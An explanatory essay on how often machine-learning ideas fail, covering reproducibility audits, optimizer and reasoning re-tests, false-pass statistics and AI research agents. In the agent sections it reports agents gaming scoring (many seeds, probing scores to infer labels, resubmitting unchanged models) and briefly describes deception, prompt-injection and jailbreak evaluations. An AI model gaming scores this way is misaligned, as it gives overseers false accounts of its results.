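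SAI, a company co-founded by a University of Chicago computer scientist, examined all 168 papers selected for talks at ICML 2026. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese press report, SAI ran the experiments of 105 papers. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80% in only eight of those 34. A second report, 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026), gives the same two counts, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. It describes the other 58 as impossible to reproduce.

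SAI reproduced 28% to 30% of the median paper's claims. The share rose to between 42% and 50% when it excluded experiments that never ran, stopped early or needed more hardware than it had. Four papers relied on models that are no longer available. Fully re-running the experiments would have cost about $8,900 for the median paper and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive one.

| Project | Papers | Criterion | Share that passed |
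|---|---|---|---|
| Raff | 255 | At least 75% of claims supported, using new code | 64% |
| Gundersen and colleagues | 22 | At least one experiment agrees | 50% |
| Gundersen and colleagues | 22 | Every completed experiment agrees | 27% |
| Salunkhe and colleagues, best agent | 100 | Central result within a set tolerance | 27% |
| ICML challenge | 2,226 | At least one claim verified | 51% |
| ICML challenge | 2,226 | Every claim verified | 12% |
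| SAI | 105 | More than 40% of claims reproduced | 32% |
| SAI | 105 | More than 80% of claims reproduced | 8% |

Agents can do much better where the methods are more uniform. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), an agent repeated calculations from computational physics papers and matched 75.8% of 571 published values to within 5%. It attempted only calculations that fit its time budget, and it mostly used one established simulation program, whereas each machine-learning paper tends to have its own code.

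Even a perfect reproduction may not show that a paper's method works as described, because the code may do something different. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 papers with any code released for them. Of the 87 papers that came with code, only eight had code for every result the agent traced, and many of the problems it found were mismatches between the paper's description and what the code did. In one of SAI's cases, the paper's main claimed advantage was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released model was produced by training 6.31%.

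### A re-test of ten training algorithms

To find out whether an idea was good, someone has to repeat the comparison under fairer conditions. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), part of the Marin project, is one of the most thorough attempts. This is a different team from the Wen and colleagues who tested experts' forecasts.

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training data. Most developers of language models use AdamW, although many papers claim that a newer optimizer trains a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues suspected that these papers compared the new optimizers with a poorly tuned AdamW, and only on small models. They tested AdamW against ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, with training data ranging from a standard ratio of about 20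 tokens per parameter to eight times that.

They first tuned every optimizer, including AdamW, in the same way. Starting close to the settings each optimizer's inventors had used, they tried a range of values for one setting at a time and kept a new value if it reduced the model's prediction error (its loss) by more than 0.003. They went through the settings repeatedly until no change helped. In one example, AdamW started with a loss of 3.298, which fell to 3.282 with a longer warmup (the period in which the learning rate rises to its peak) and then to 3.263 with a smaller batch.

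Repeating the full search for every model size would have taken too much compute, so the team identified which settings had to change as models grew and tuned only those on the medium-sized models. For the largest model, they fitted a formula that predicted the best settings from the model's size and the amount of data. They checked the formula with a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best one found in that search.

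They then had to turn differences in loss into speedups. For each model size up to 520 million parameters, they fitted a curve for the loss AdamW reaches after training on *D* tokens,

*L*(*D*) = α*D*^(−*B*) + β,

where α, *B* and β are constants estimated from the runs. If a new optimizer reaches some loss after 10 billion tokens, and the curve shows that AdamW would need 13 billion to get there, the speedup is 1.3.

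None of the ten alternatives came near a twofold speedup, and the best reached 1.4 times, on the smallest model. The most successful optimizers, including Muon, adjust whole tables of parameters together instead of each number separately. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models of up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size they no longer improved benchmark scores. After the longest training runs, the AdamW model averaged 67.15% on ten benchmarks and the Muon model 66.98%.

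Most of the missing speedup had come from the old baselines. Several of the papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 model. When Wen, Hall and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW trained a model of 100 million parameters up to twice as fast. An optimizer no better than AdamW could therefore have appeared to double the speed of training if its inventors had tuned it but not AdamW.

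The optimizer Soap supports this explanation. Its inventors were among the few who had tuned AdamW's settings separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to the re-test result.

However, tuning the baseline is not always enough. Sophia's developers tuned the learning rate of AdamW, the optimizer they compared theirs with, but their program did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW work best at an unusually low rate. With properly shuffled data, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 500 million parameters.

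Giving both methods identical settings can be unfair too. Weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters during training, worked best at about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would handicap at least one of them. The result can also depend on when the comparison is made, because the loss curves of two optimizers can cross late in training.

How many of the ten ideas failed depends on whether success means matching the published claim or beating the tuned AdamW. Four of the optimizers had published claims of a twofold speedup, and none achieved it. A fifth, Soap, roughly achieved its claimed speedup of 1.4 times. But seven of the ten gave some speedup over the tuned AdamW on the smaller models. Two of the other three, Lion and a version of AdamW called Adam-mini, aim to save memory and trained almost as fast as AdamW, so it would be harsh to call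 them failures.

### Gains in mathematical reasoning

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested methods for making small language models better at mathematics. Many of these methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and is rewarded for correct answers. The team ran the released models on the same hardware and software, used the answer-generating settings that worked best for each model, and averaged the scores over three or ten runs, depending on the test.

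Six of the methods aimed to improve the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a family of small models already trained on the written reasoning of a much larger one. Only one of the six, DeepScaleR, gave a clear improvement across the tests. The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, including the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. In the re-test, its three versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from.

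Two more methods, II-Thought and FastCuRL, did better on AIME 2024, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain on the 2025 edition and concluded that the methods had overfitted, or become too specialized to the older tests. That conclusion may be slightly too strong for FastCuRL, which gained 7.6 points on the 2024 problems and 4.7 on the 2025 ones. The 4.7-point gain is about 2.3 standard errors if the only uncertainty is the variation between repetitions. However, each edition has only 30 problems, and averaging over repetitions does not remove the uncertainty due to the choice of problems.

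The choice of baseline had an even larger effect on four other reinforcement-learning methods, which started from the Qwen2.5 models. All four clearly improved on the raw models. But Qwen's developers had also released versions trained to follow instructions, and by the team's account only Open Reasoner-Zero consistently beat those, although it scored lower on one of the six tests (31.6% against 34.9%). A paper that used the raw model as its baseline could therefore truthfully report a large gain from a method that was worse than an existing alternative.

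The re-test confirmed very little in one research direction, but supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, held up much better. The team reports that all five methods of this kind beat the instruction-trained models and that the gains mostly carried over to the 2025 problems.

### Earlier re-tests

Gundersen and colleagues cite two earlier studies, both from 2018, with similar results. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom found that an older type of language model, when properly adjusted, outperformed more recent ones. Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that newer versions of an image-generating method consistently beat the original.

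In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to reproduce 18 neural-network methods for recommending products or films, and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods could often beat six of those seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim found that methods for teaching models to judge similarity had improved only marginally over the years, although the papers proposing them had claimed large gains. With proper tuning, most of the methods performed about equally well.

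In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues tested changes to the Transformer, the design behind most language models. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that did either were minor or had been developed in the codebase the team used for the re-test. This suggests that some ideas depend on details of the surrounding code, as several of the speedrun improvements did.

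| Methods re-tested | Number | Criterion | Held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| New optimizers with a published speedup | 5 | Roughly the speedup claimed | 1 (20%) |
| New optimizers | 10 | Any speedup over tuned AdamW on smaller models | 7 (70%) |
| Reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 6 | Clear gain across old and new tests | 1 (17%) |
| Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 | 4 | Better than the raw model | 4 (100%) |
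| Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 | 4 | Better than the instruction-trained model | 1 (25%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions | 5 | Better than the instruction-trained model | 5 (100%) |
| Neural recommendation methods | 7 | Not often beaten by simple methods | 1 (14%) |

An average of these rows would not mean much, because some of them count the same methods twice and the criteria differ. The samples are also tiny. One success in six is compatible with an underlying success rate from under 1% to 64%.

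### How a useless idea passes its first test

Fraud isn't needed to explain any of the failed methods above. An honest researcher can report a gain from a useless idea for several reasons, and each one raises *b*, the chance that a bad idea passes the filter.

The simplest way to get an improvement that fails when re-tested is to run too few repetitions. A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a program, such as which words a model picks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues changed only the seed, scores on small mathematics tests moved by 5 to 15 percentage points. Running the same model on different hardware changed its average score by up to 8 points.

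On AIME 2024, the scores of the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill model had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across random seeds. Suppose a new training method leaves this model as good as before, and the inventor runs the old and new versions once each. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 4.8 × √2 = 6.8 points, so the useless method has a 23% chance of scoring at least five points higher. If the inventor runs each version ten times and compares the averages, the chance falls to 1%.

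Unequal tuning can do more damage. Suppose a researcher tries *n* settings of a useless new method and *m* settings of the baseline, and reports the best score for each. If the new method is no better or worse than the old one, the highest of all the scores is equally likely to come from any of the runs. The new method therefore wins with probability

*n* / (*n* + *m*).

In the invented project on the order of training examples, the researcher ran the easy-first order fourteen times. If the researcher had run random order only once, easy-first would have had a 93% chance of winning even if the order made no difference. With fourteen runs of each, that chance is 50%, so even a fair comparison needs a margin larger than the noise.

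Choosing among benchmarks has much the same effect. If a useless idea has a 5% chance of a significant gain on any one benchmark, and a researcher tries five independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one gain is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. She can then build the paper around the benchmark that showed the gain. Results on related benchmarks tend to be correlated, which lowers this chance, but she may also be choosing among different models, measures and stopping points, which raises it.

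A higher false-pass rate lowers the share of published gains that are real, and the filter formula can estimate by how much. If 10% of tested ideas are good and experiments detect real gains 80% of the time (80% power), then at a 5% false-pass rate, 100 ideas yield eight real gains and 4.5 false ones, so 64% of reported gains are real. At a 20% false-pass rate, the number of false gains rises to 18, and only 31% of reported gains are real.

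| Chance that a useless idea passes | Real gains per 100 ideas | False gains per 100 ideas | Share of reported gains that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| 10% | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| 20% | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| 50% | 8 | 45 | 15% |

If each new idea got fourteen tuning runs and the baseline got one, almost every good idea would pass, but so would 93% of the useless ones. About 11% of reported gains would then be real, barely more than the 10% of untested ideas that are good.

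The formula also predicts the results of re-tests. Suppose a careful re-test again detects 80% of real gains and passes 5% of useless ideas. It should confirm 53% of the reported gains in a field where the original false-pass rate was 5%, and 28% in a field where it was 20%. The confirmation rates of one in five for optimizers and one in six for reinforcement learning look more like the second kind of field, but too few methods were re-tested to rule out the first. In the field with the 20% rate, 31% of all reported gains are real, compared with 88% of those that pass the re-test.

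### Are re-tests fair to the new methods?

Researchers are more likely to re-test a field if they already doubt its results. Hochlehnert and colleagues say that inconsistent claims about reasoning prompted their study, and the optimizer team began with puzzling speedups that few developers were using. Failure rates in such fields are probably higher than in machine learning as a whole. A skeptical re-test can still confirm most of the results it examines, as it did for supervised fine-tuning, but this does not remove the bias.

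Some selection works in the other direction. Re-testers usually need working code or a released model, and they tend to pick well-known methods. We do not know which bias is larger, because nobody has drawn a random sample of published machine-learning methods and compared each with a tuned baseline. The SAI audit covered a complete set of papers, but it checked reported numbers rather than comparing the methods with tuned baselines.

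A good method can also fail a re-test because the re-testers tuned it too little. Its inventors may have spent months learning which settings matter, while the re-testers must divide their time among ten methods. Too little tuning lowers the re-test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real gain. In the field where 31% of reported gains are real, a re-test that detects only half of the real gains would confirm 19% of reported gains instead of 28%, even though the same share are real.

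Two re-tests of optimizers from 2025 disagreed about whether Mars beats Muon. Semenov and colleagues found that Mars and another method, AdEMAMix, beat Muon, while Wen, Hall and colleagues found that Muon beat Mars. Wen, Hall and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most careful tuning with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen, Hall and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. Mars and AdEMAMix smooth out random variation between batches, which helps most when the batches are small.

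The two teams used more similar batches for their larger models but tuned them differently. Wen, Hall and colleagues searched more widely for learning rates and settled on values of 0.004 to 0.008, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 in the other study. They also tuned two parts of Muon separately, which improved its results. This explanation comes from only one of the two teams, which calls it an initial investigation. But if two careful teams can rank the same methods differently, a single failed re-test should not count as a refutation.

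The ideas that passed only narrowly may still be useful. A speedup of 1.1 is far below the twofold gain in the papers, but it would let a developer reach the same loss with 9% less data. Pretraining accounted for over 95% of the cost of training DeepSeek V3, a large model from 2024, so a saving of that size could be worth a great deal. The speedrun contestants celebrated a gain of 0.7%. But some of the benefit may disappear in practice, because the re-test measured speed in tokens, and Muon and similar optimizers need up to 10% more computing per step.

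Muon has also had at least one major adoption outside these comparisons. The developers of Kimi K2, a much larger language model, trained it with a variant of Muon. This doesn't prove that Muon was the better choice at that scale, because testing that would have required training the model again with AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues extrapolated from their own results that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model of 7 billion parameters, at least with the standard amount of data, but they trained no model larger than 1.2 billion parameters. So far, Muon has not achieved its claimed speedup when re-tested, though it has sped up the training of small models.

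### Why the failure rates cannot be added

The failure rate on re-testing can't simply be added to the failure rate before publication to get a total for the field, because it is a share of the few ideas that were published, not of all the ideas researchers tried.

In the example with a false-pass rate of 20%, researchers try 100 ideas, of which ten are good. Eight good ideas and 18 useless ones pass the first test, so 74% of ideas fail. About seven of these 26 pass a careful re-test, so 72% of them fail. The share of the original ideas that survives both tests is the product of the two pass rates, 26% and 28%, which is about 7%. The failure rates can't be added, because they would total 146%.

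Real figures cannot be multiplied this way because the re-tested methods are not a fair sample of everything that passed. Most published methods are never re-tested, and those that are come disproportionately from well-known papers and disputed fields. Researchers also leave most of their failures unpublished, so the number of ideas they started with is unknown.

Combining re-test results with a laboratory's own log would also require both to use the same criteria for success. An optimizer that makes training 1.1 times as fast as its baseline would count as a success in the log but as a failure in a re-test of the claim that it doubles the speed, so the combined record would count one idea as both.

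Good ideas can also fail tests. In the example, about seven ideas survive, although ten were good, because the first test wrongly rejects two good ideas and the re-test rejects one or two more. Re-tests catch useless ideas that were published by mistake, but they cannot recover good ideas that researchers gave up on before publication, because nobody else knows those ideas exist.

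## How many of the agents' attempts fail

An AI agent's software can log every attempt, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that such logs preserve negative results and dead ends. Agents' failures should therefore be easier to count than people's, but the published counts start at different stages of the work, and some developers publish none.

### One winner from about 150 methods

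In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested agents that used Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten unwanted behaviors for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, ranked a few candidate methods and described its first choice in a short paper before training anything. A second copy of Claude then checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark's questions. The agents wrote 1,601 short papers, and the reported method for each behavior was the best of roughly 150 that they trained and scored.

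The ten winners are 0.6% of the 1,601 methods, but this share is not a success rate, because the study reports one winner per behavior however many methods the agents try. If the agents had stopped halfway, the share would have doubled even though their ideas were no better. The 1,601 also leaves out candidates that the agents ranked but never wrote up, so the methods it counts had already passed one filter.

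Many of the losing methods may have worked, so counting every method that did not win as a failure would be too harsh. For two of the behaviors, Chen and colleagues took four methods from different points in the ranking and tested them with Petri, a tool in which one model questions another and a judge rates the second model's worst behavior from 1 to 10, with lower scores being better. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, the winner 5.7 and a method near the middle of the ranking 5.4. On prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, the three scores were 8.7, 2.1 and 2.5. However, four methods per behavior is a small sample, and the ranking left out methods that scored zero or failed the capability check.

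Counting every method with a positive score as a success would be too generous. The deception method that ranked last scored just above zero on the benchmarks, but it scored 8.1 on Petri, worse than the untrained model. Chen and colleagues plot the scores of all their agents' methods but don't say how many were above zero, so we can't calculate the agents' failure rate by the criterion the study applied to the 30 human ideas.

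### One experiment counted from two stages

In a side experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues ran three teams of eight agents and scored each team on a single benchmark instead of several. The agents proposed 1,188 methods, then trained and scored 453. Of these, 405 passed two checks, one for lost abilities and one for refusing harmless requests.

The pass rate is 34% of all proposals but 89% of the methods that were scored. The rates differ because the agents never trained and scored 735 of the proposals, which make up most of the 66% counted as failures. Chen and colleagues do not say what happened to these proposals. Some may have broken the rules, and the agents may have dropped others for a method they preferred.

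The 89% is also not the share of methods that worked, because the checks look for damage and a method that changed nothing would pass both. On two of the three benchmarks, the methods that failed the refusal check had much better safety scores than those that passed. They closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on one benchmark and 95% on the other, while the accepted methods closed 29% and 43%. A model that refuses nearly everything is hard to jailbreak, and the most extreme rejected model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

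Each of the three winning methods did well on the jailbreak benchmark its team had used, but on three related benchmarks the team had not used, its average score was within 0.03 of the untrained model's. If success means making a model more resistant to unfamiliar jailbreaks, all three failed, and nobody tested the other 402 accepted methods this way. The main runs, which scored methods on several benchmarks at once, produced more general methods. In those runs, the top method for each of the ten behaviors beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

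Chen and colleagues also had twelve agents spend a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behavior at once, first in a model with 32 billion parameters and then in one with 72 billion. For these runs, they published both how many attempts passed the checks and how many improved every behavior.

| | 32-billion model | 72-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts scored | 340 | 227 |
| Passed every check | 267 (79%) | 137 (60%) |
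| Improved all ten behaviors | 116 (34%) | 141 (62%) |

On the smaller model, at least 151 attempts passed the checks without improving all ten behaviors. On the larger model, at least four attempts improved all ten but failed a check, usually because the model refused too much. A failure rate based only on the checks would have missed the first group and wrongly included the second.

### Twenty-one successes from about 5,000 ideas

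*DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that worked on three machine-learning problems for about a month. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the research process and Claude 4 Opus wrote the code. For each problem, the system started from a recently published method, and an idea counted as a success if it beat that method.

| Problem | Ideas | Tested | Succeeded | Success rate when tested |
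|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI-written text | 2,472 | 600 | 7 | 1.2% |
| Finding which agent caused a team's failure | 1,077 | 196 | 12 | 6.1% |
| Speeding up language models | 1,330 | 312 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Total | 4,879 | 1,108 | 21 | 1.9% |

The failure rate is 99.6% if we count every idea and 98.1% if we count only those the system tested. The tests used more than 20,000 processor-hours, or about 950 for each success.

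Many of the ideas were never properly tested. Experts examined a sample of 300 failures and found that about 60% had stopped early because of coding errors. Most of the others either made no difference or made the results worse. If the sample was typical, about 435 of the 1,087 failures came from tests that ran properly. Adding the 21 successes gives about 456 proper tests, of which 95% failed. The success rate among these tests is about 4.6%, compared with 1.9% for all attempts.

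A language model rated each idea from 0 to 100 for usefulness, quality and the value of exploring it, and the system tested the idea with the highest weighted total. When Weng and colleagues tested 100 random ideas for each problem, the success rate was "effectively zero". At the success rates in the table, those 300 ideas would have produced about eight successes, so the ratings probably helped the system choose among its own ideas.

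The random test does not rule out good ideas among those left untested. Even if none of the 300 succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as 1%. At that rate, the 4,879 would include nearly 50 good ideas, more than twice as many as the system found.

The 21 methods that beat a baseline also vary widely in value. The best method for finding the cause of a failure raised accuracy on one test set from 17% to 47%, while the best method for speeding up language models made them 1.9% faster. Weng and colleagues had the system write papers on five of its methods and asked three experienced reviewers to score them. The average score was 5.0 out of 10, close to the 5.08 average for papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2025, so beating a baseline did not guarantee a paper that a conference would accept.

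### Ten ideas and up to fifty revisions

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, gave their system the more modest goal of finding one improvement to each of three published methods. The system used Claude Sonnet 4 to write code. It took about ten ideas to find one that worked, a failure rate of around 90%. But people rejected some of the ideas before the system tested them, so the failure rate among tested ideas must have been lower.

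For each idea, the system had up to 12 rounds to produce a working program and up to 50 more to improve it. It stopped as soon as a version beat the baseline. If each of 50 independent rounds had a 5% chance of a false success, a useless idea would pass 92% of the time. The revisions are not independent, so the real risk is probably smaller, but Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that the system may have found some of its improvements by chance.

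Some apparent improvements were mistakes. One task was to tell images of familiar categories from images of unfamiliar ones. The agent often adjusted each image's score using statistics from the rest of its batch. But each test batch contained only familiar or only unfamiliar images, so the adjustment gave the method information about the answer. A researcher who knew the field could see that the gain was invalid, but an automatic count would have included it as a success.

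Miyai and colleagues made a further selection before comparing their system with others. They had it write 18 papers, six for each of three published methods, and chose the best paper for each method. An AI reviewer gave all 18 papers an average of 5.30 out of 10 and the chosen three an average of 5.75, so the selection raised the average by 0.45 points.

The table lists the agents' failure rates. Each rate depends on the criterion and the starting point, so the rows can't be used to rank the systems.

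| Study | Model and year | Counted from | Criterion | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, jailbreaks | Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | 1,188 proposals | Scored and passed the checks | 66% |
| Chen and colleagues, jailbreaks | Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | 453 scored methods | Passed the checks | 11% |
| Chen and colleagues, 32-billion model | Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | 340 scored attempts | Improved all ten behaviors | 66% |
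| Weng and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, 2025 | 4,879 ideas | Beat the published method | 99.6% |
| Weng and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, 2025 | 1,108 tested ideas | Beat the published method | 98.1% |
| Miyai and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | About 10 ideas | Beat the published method | About 90% |

### Results without a count

The study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues reports one of the largest gains by AI agents, but not how many ideas they tried. The problem was to train a strong model using only the labels produced by a weaker one. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered,

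(score − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score),

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Nine agents using Claude Opus 4.6 worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97.

For the human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods. The simplest trained the strong model on all the weak model's labels, and another used only the labels the weak model was confident about. A third drew on what the strong model already knew, and the fourth trained the strong model to write critiques that helped the weak model judge. The best method reached 0.23. The baseline tested published methods on a new problem, so it doesn't show how often new human ideas fail.

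There is no count of failed attempts for the agents either. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93, but these are the ones that survived. A training run took less than two hours, so the agents had time for hundreds of runs.

The agents could also submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, and some cheated by trying many random seeds and keeping the best, or by changing a single answer and watching the score to learn the correct label. The researchers therefore tried two of the methods on new datasets. The best one worked on both mathematics and coding, while the other worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

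Even less information is available about AI Scientist-v2, whose papers have appeared at conference workshops, and Zochi, a system from the company Intology. When Weng and colleagues and Miyai and colleagues compared their own systems with these two, each group had only three public papers from AI Scientist-v2 and two from Zochi. Weng and colleagues warn that the developers may have chosen which papers to make public, in which case the papers may not represent what the systems usually produce.

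A developer who submits 20 papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance, has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Human editing can also make the output look better. Miyai and colleagues report that some recent AI-generated papers, including Zochi's, had some manual editing after the system wrote them.

### Near-duplicates and repeated runs

The published studies count each attempt separately, although many attempts are nearly the same. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another. *IDEAgent* (2026), which describes a system for producing more varied ideas, also notes that existing systems often generate very similar ideas.

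Chen and colleagues measured variety by sorting the methods into families and calculating the Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of methods in family *i*. The quantity 2^*H* is the number of equally common families that would give the same entropy. In the jailbreak test that started five agents from five different human ideas, the methods fell into eight possible families and began at 1.9 bits, equivalent to 3.7 families. By the second half of the run they were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families. A family is much broader than an idea and is closer to a research direction, so the number of distinct ideas lies somewhere between the number of families and the number of methods.

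Counting near-duplicates as separate attempts can make the failure rate too high or too low. Suppose an agent tests 100 ideas in ten versions each, and five of the ideas work, each in only one version. The failure rate is 99.5% by attempts and 95% by ideas. Another agent tests 20 ideas once, finds one that works, and makes 30 small edits to it, all of which also work. Its failure rate is only 38% by attempts, but it is still 95% by ideas, so the two agents choose ideas equally well.

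Exact repeats are easier to remove. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those involved resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a luckier score. Removing the 26 would shrink the denominator by less than 2%. Repeats have more effect on which method wins, because each one gives the same method another chance to come first. One reached the top three for its behavior, but none became a reported method.

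### Later attempts learn from earlier ones

An agent that can see earlier scores does not make independent attempts. DeepScientist developed its three best methods for detecting AI-written text in sequence, each building on the one before. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that their agents did much worse when given a list of specific ideas in advance than when given only loose directions. Many of the listed ideas sounded sensible but did not work, and agents committed to them could not change course after early bad results.

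Sharing results between agents may help too. In one test by Chen and colleagues, agents closed 23.3% of the gap when they could read each other's findings and 17.1% when they could not. But this compares only one run of each kind, and repeated runs of the same kind differed by more than these two did.

If agents learn as they go, the failure rate depends on which attempts we count. Across Chen and colleagues' ten main runs, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the attempts. Later methods started from better examples, so they should have beaten the untrained model more often, but the best method so far was harder to beat.

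Setting a new record becomes rarer even if the attempts get no worse. Suppose that 150 methods are equally good and their scores differ only by luck. The first sets a record automatically, the second has a one-in-two chance of beating it, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. The expected number of records is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/150 ≈ 5.6,

so about 96% of the attempts fail to set a record, although none of the methods is worse than the others.

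In the two week-long runs, the last 41 attempts on the 32-billion-parameter model and the last 112 on the 72-billion-parameter model failed to beat the best earlier result. If every attempt had the same chance of being the best, stretches at least that long would occur 88% and 51% of the time, respectively. These final failures are therefore weak evidence that the agents had run out of good ideas.

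## Which denominator makes a fair comparison

Suppose a human researcher tests four ideas, each with a 20% chance of working, and an AI agent tests 150 ideas, each with a 5% chance. Each of the human's ideas is four times as likely to work as one of the agent's. But the human has a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁴), while the agent's chance is above 99.9% (1 − 0.95¹⁵⁰). On average, the human gets 0.8 successes and the agent gets 7.5.

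The human's idea is the better choice for someone who can run only one experiment, but the agent is better for someone who needs one working method and can run experiments cheaply. Several other ways to count are possible, and they don't all favor the same side.

### Ideas and directions

Dividing successes by the number of ideas proposed measures how good a researcher's ideas are before any screening. If the human proposed 20 ideas before choosing four, and the agent proposed 600 before choosing 150, their success rates are 4% and 1.25%. In practice this measure is biased against agents, because their discarded ideas are more likely to be recorded.

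Including untested ideas in the denominator also distorts comparisons between agents. With them included, Miyai and colleagues' system succeeded about 24 times as often as Weng and colleagues'. But Weng and colleagues' system tested fewer than a quarter of its ideas, and if we count only tested ideas, Miyai and colleagues' system succeeded about five times as often.

The failure rate among tested ideas measures how well a researcher chooses which ideas to test. It favors whoever screens ideas strictly and tests few of them, which at present usually means humans. Calculating it requires a log of every test and a rule for when a test has begun. Without that rule, a researcher can decide after a crash that the test never started. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), which concerns AI systems that carry out physical experiments, recommends choosing the unit of success before collecting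 data and counts every trial that meets a stated starting condition, including interrupted ones.

Using directions begun as the denominator shows how likely a researcher is to have at least one success on a problem. As given above, the chance is 59% for the human and 99.9% for the agent. This measure favors whoever makes more attempts, and the agent's chance passes the human's at its 18th idea. However, the calculation assumes that the agent's ideas succeed or fail independently, and agents often produce near-duplicates. If the 150 attempts were 15 ideas in ten versions each, and all versions of an idea succeeded or failed together, the agent's chance of any success would be 54%, slightly below the human's. This denominator also requires a list of every direction started, including abandoned ones, which few research groups keep.

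### Papers submitted

Using submitted papers as the denominator favors whoever is more selective about what to submit. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, tests them and writes papers. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop on unexpected negative results. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as it had agreed in advance.

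The success rate was therefore one in three submissions. But people had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, checking whether the idea suited the workshop, the code was correct and the format was right. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this selection the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. A measure of how often the system succeeds should include those others in the denominator.

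One acceptance in three is also hard to compare with the human rate. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and if three papers each had a 70% chance, at most one would be accepted 22% of the time. The accepted paper reported a negative result, so its idea would probably count as a failure if success meant beating a baseline.

Submissions can also hide false successes. Suppose that in the invented example every good idea passes its test and a useless one has a 5% chance of passing by luck. On average, the human then has 0.8 real successes and 0.16 false ones, and the agent has 7.5 real and 7.1 false. If both write a paper about every idea that passes, 83% of the human's papers are right, compared with 51% of the agent's.

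### Hours and money

Counting human hours shows how much scarce expert time each success takes. It usually favors agents, although someone still has to check their results. If the human spends eight hours on each idea, and a second person spends ten hours checking each apparent success from either side, a real success takes 52 human hours on the human's side and about 20 on the agent's. This measure requires time sheets that include supervision and preparation. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each of their eight test problems took 30 hours to design and build. A laboratory that prepares such a problem only for an agent should add those hours to the agent's side.

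Elapsed time and working time can differ widely. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an agent that ran chemistry experiments on an automated platform. The campaign lasted five days and eight hours, but the platform was in use for 34 hours and the agent ran for only two hours and 16 minutes. Most of the idle time came from nights and a stop to prepare hardware.

The same study shows how much a matched budget can change a comparison. The agent reached a yield of 58.8% in 23 experiments, and a human-directed campaign reached 70.9% in 50. When both had spent the same amount on materials, the human-directed campaign had reached 63.9%, which narrows the gap from 12 points to five.

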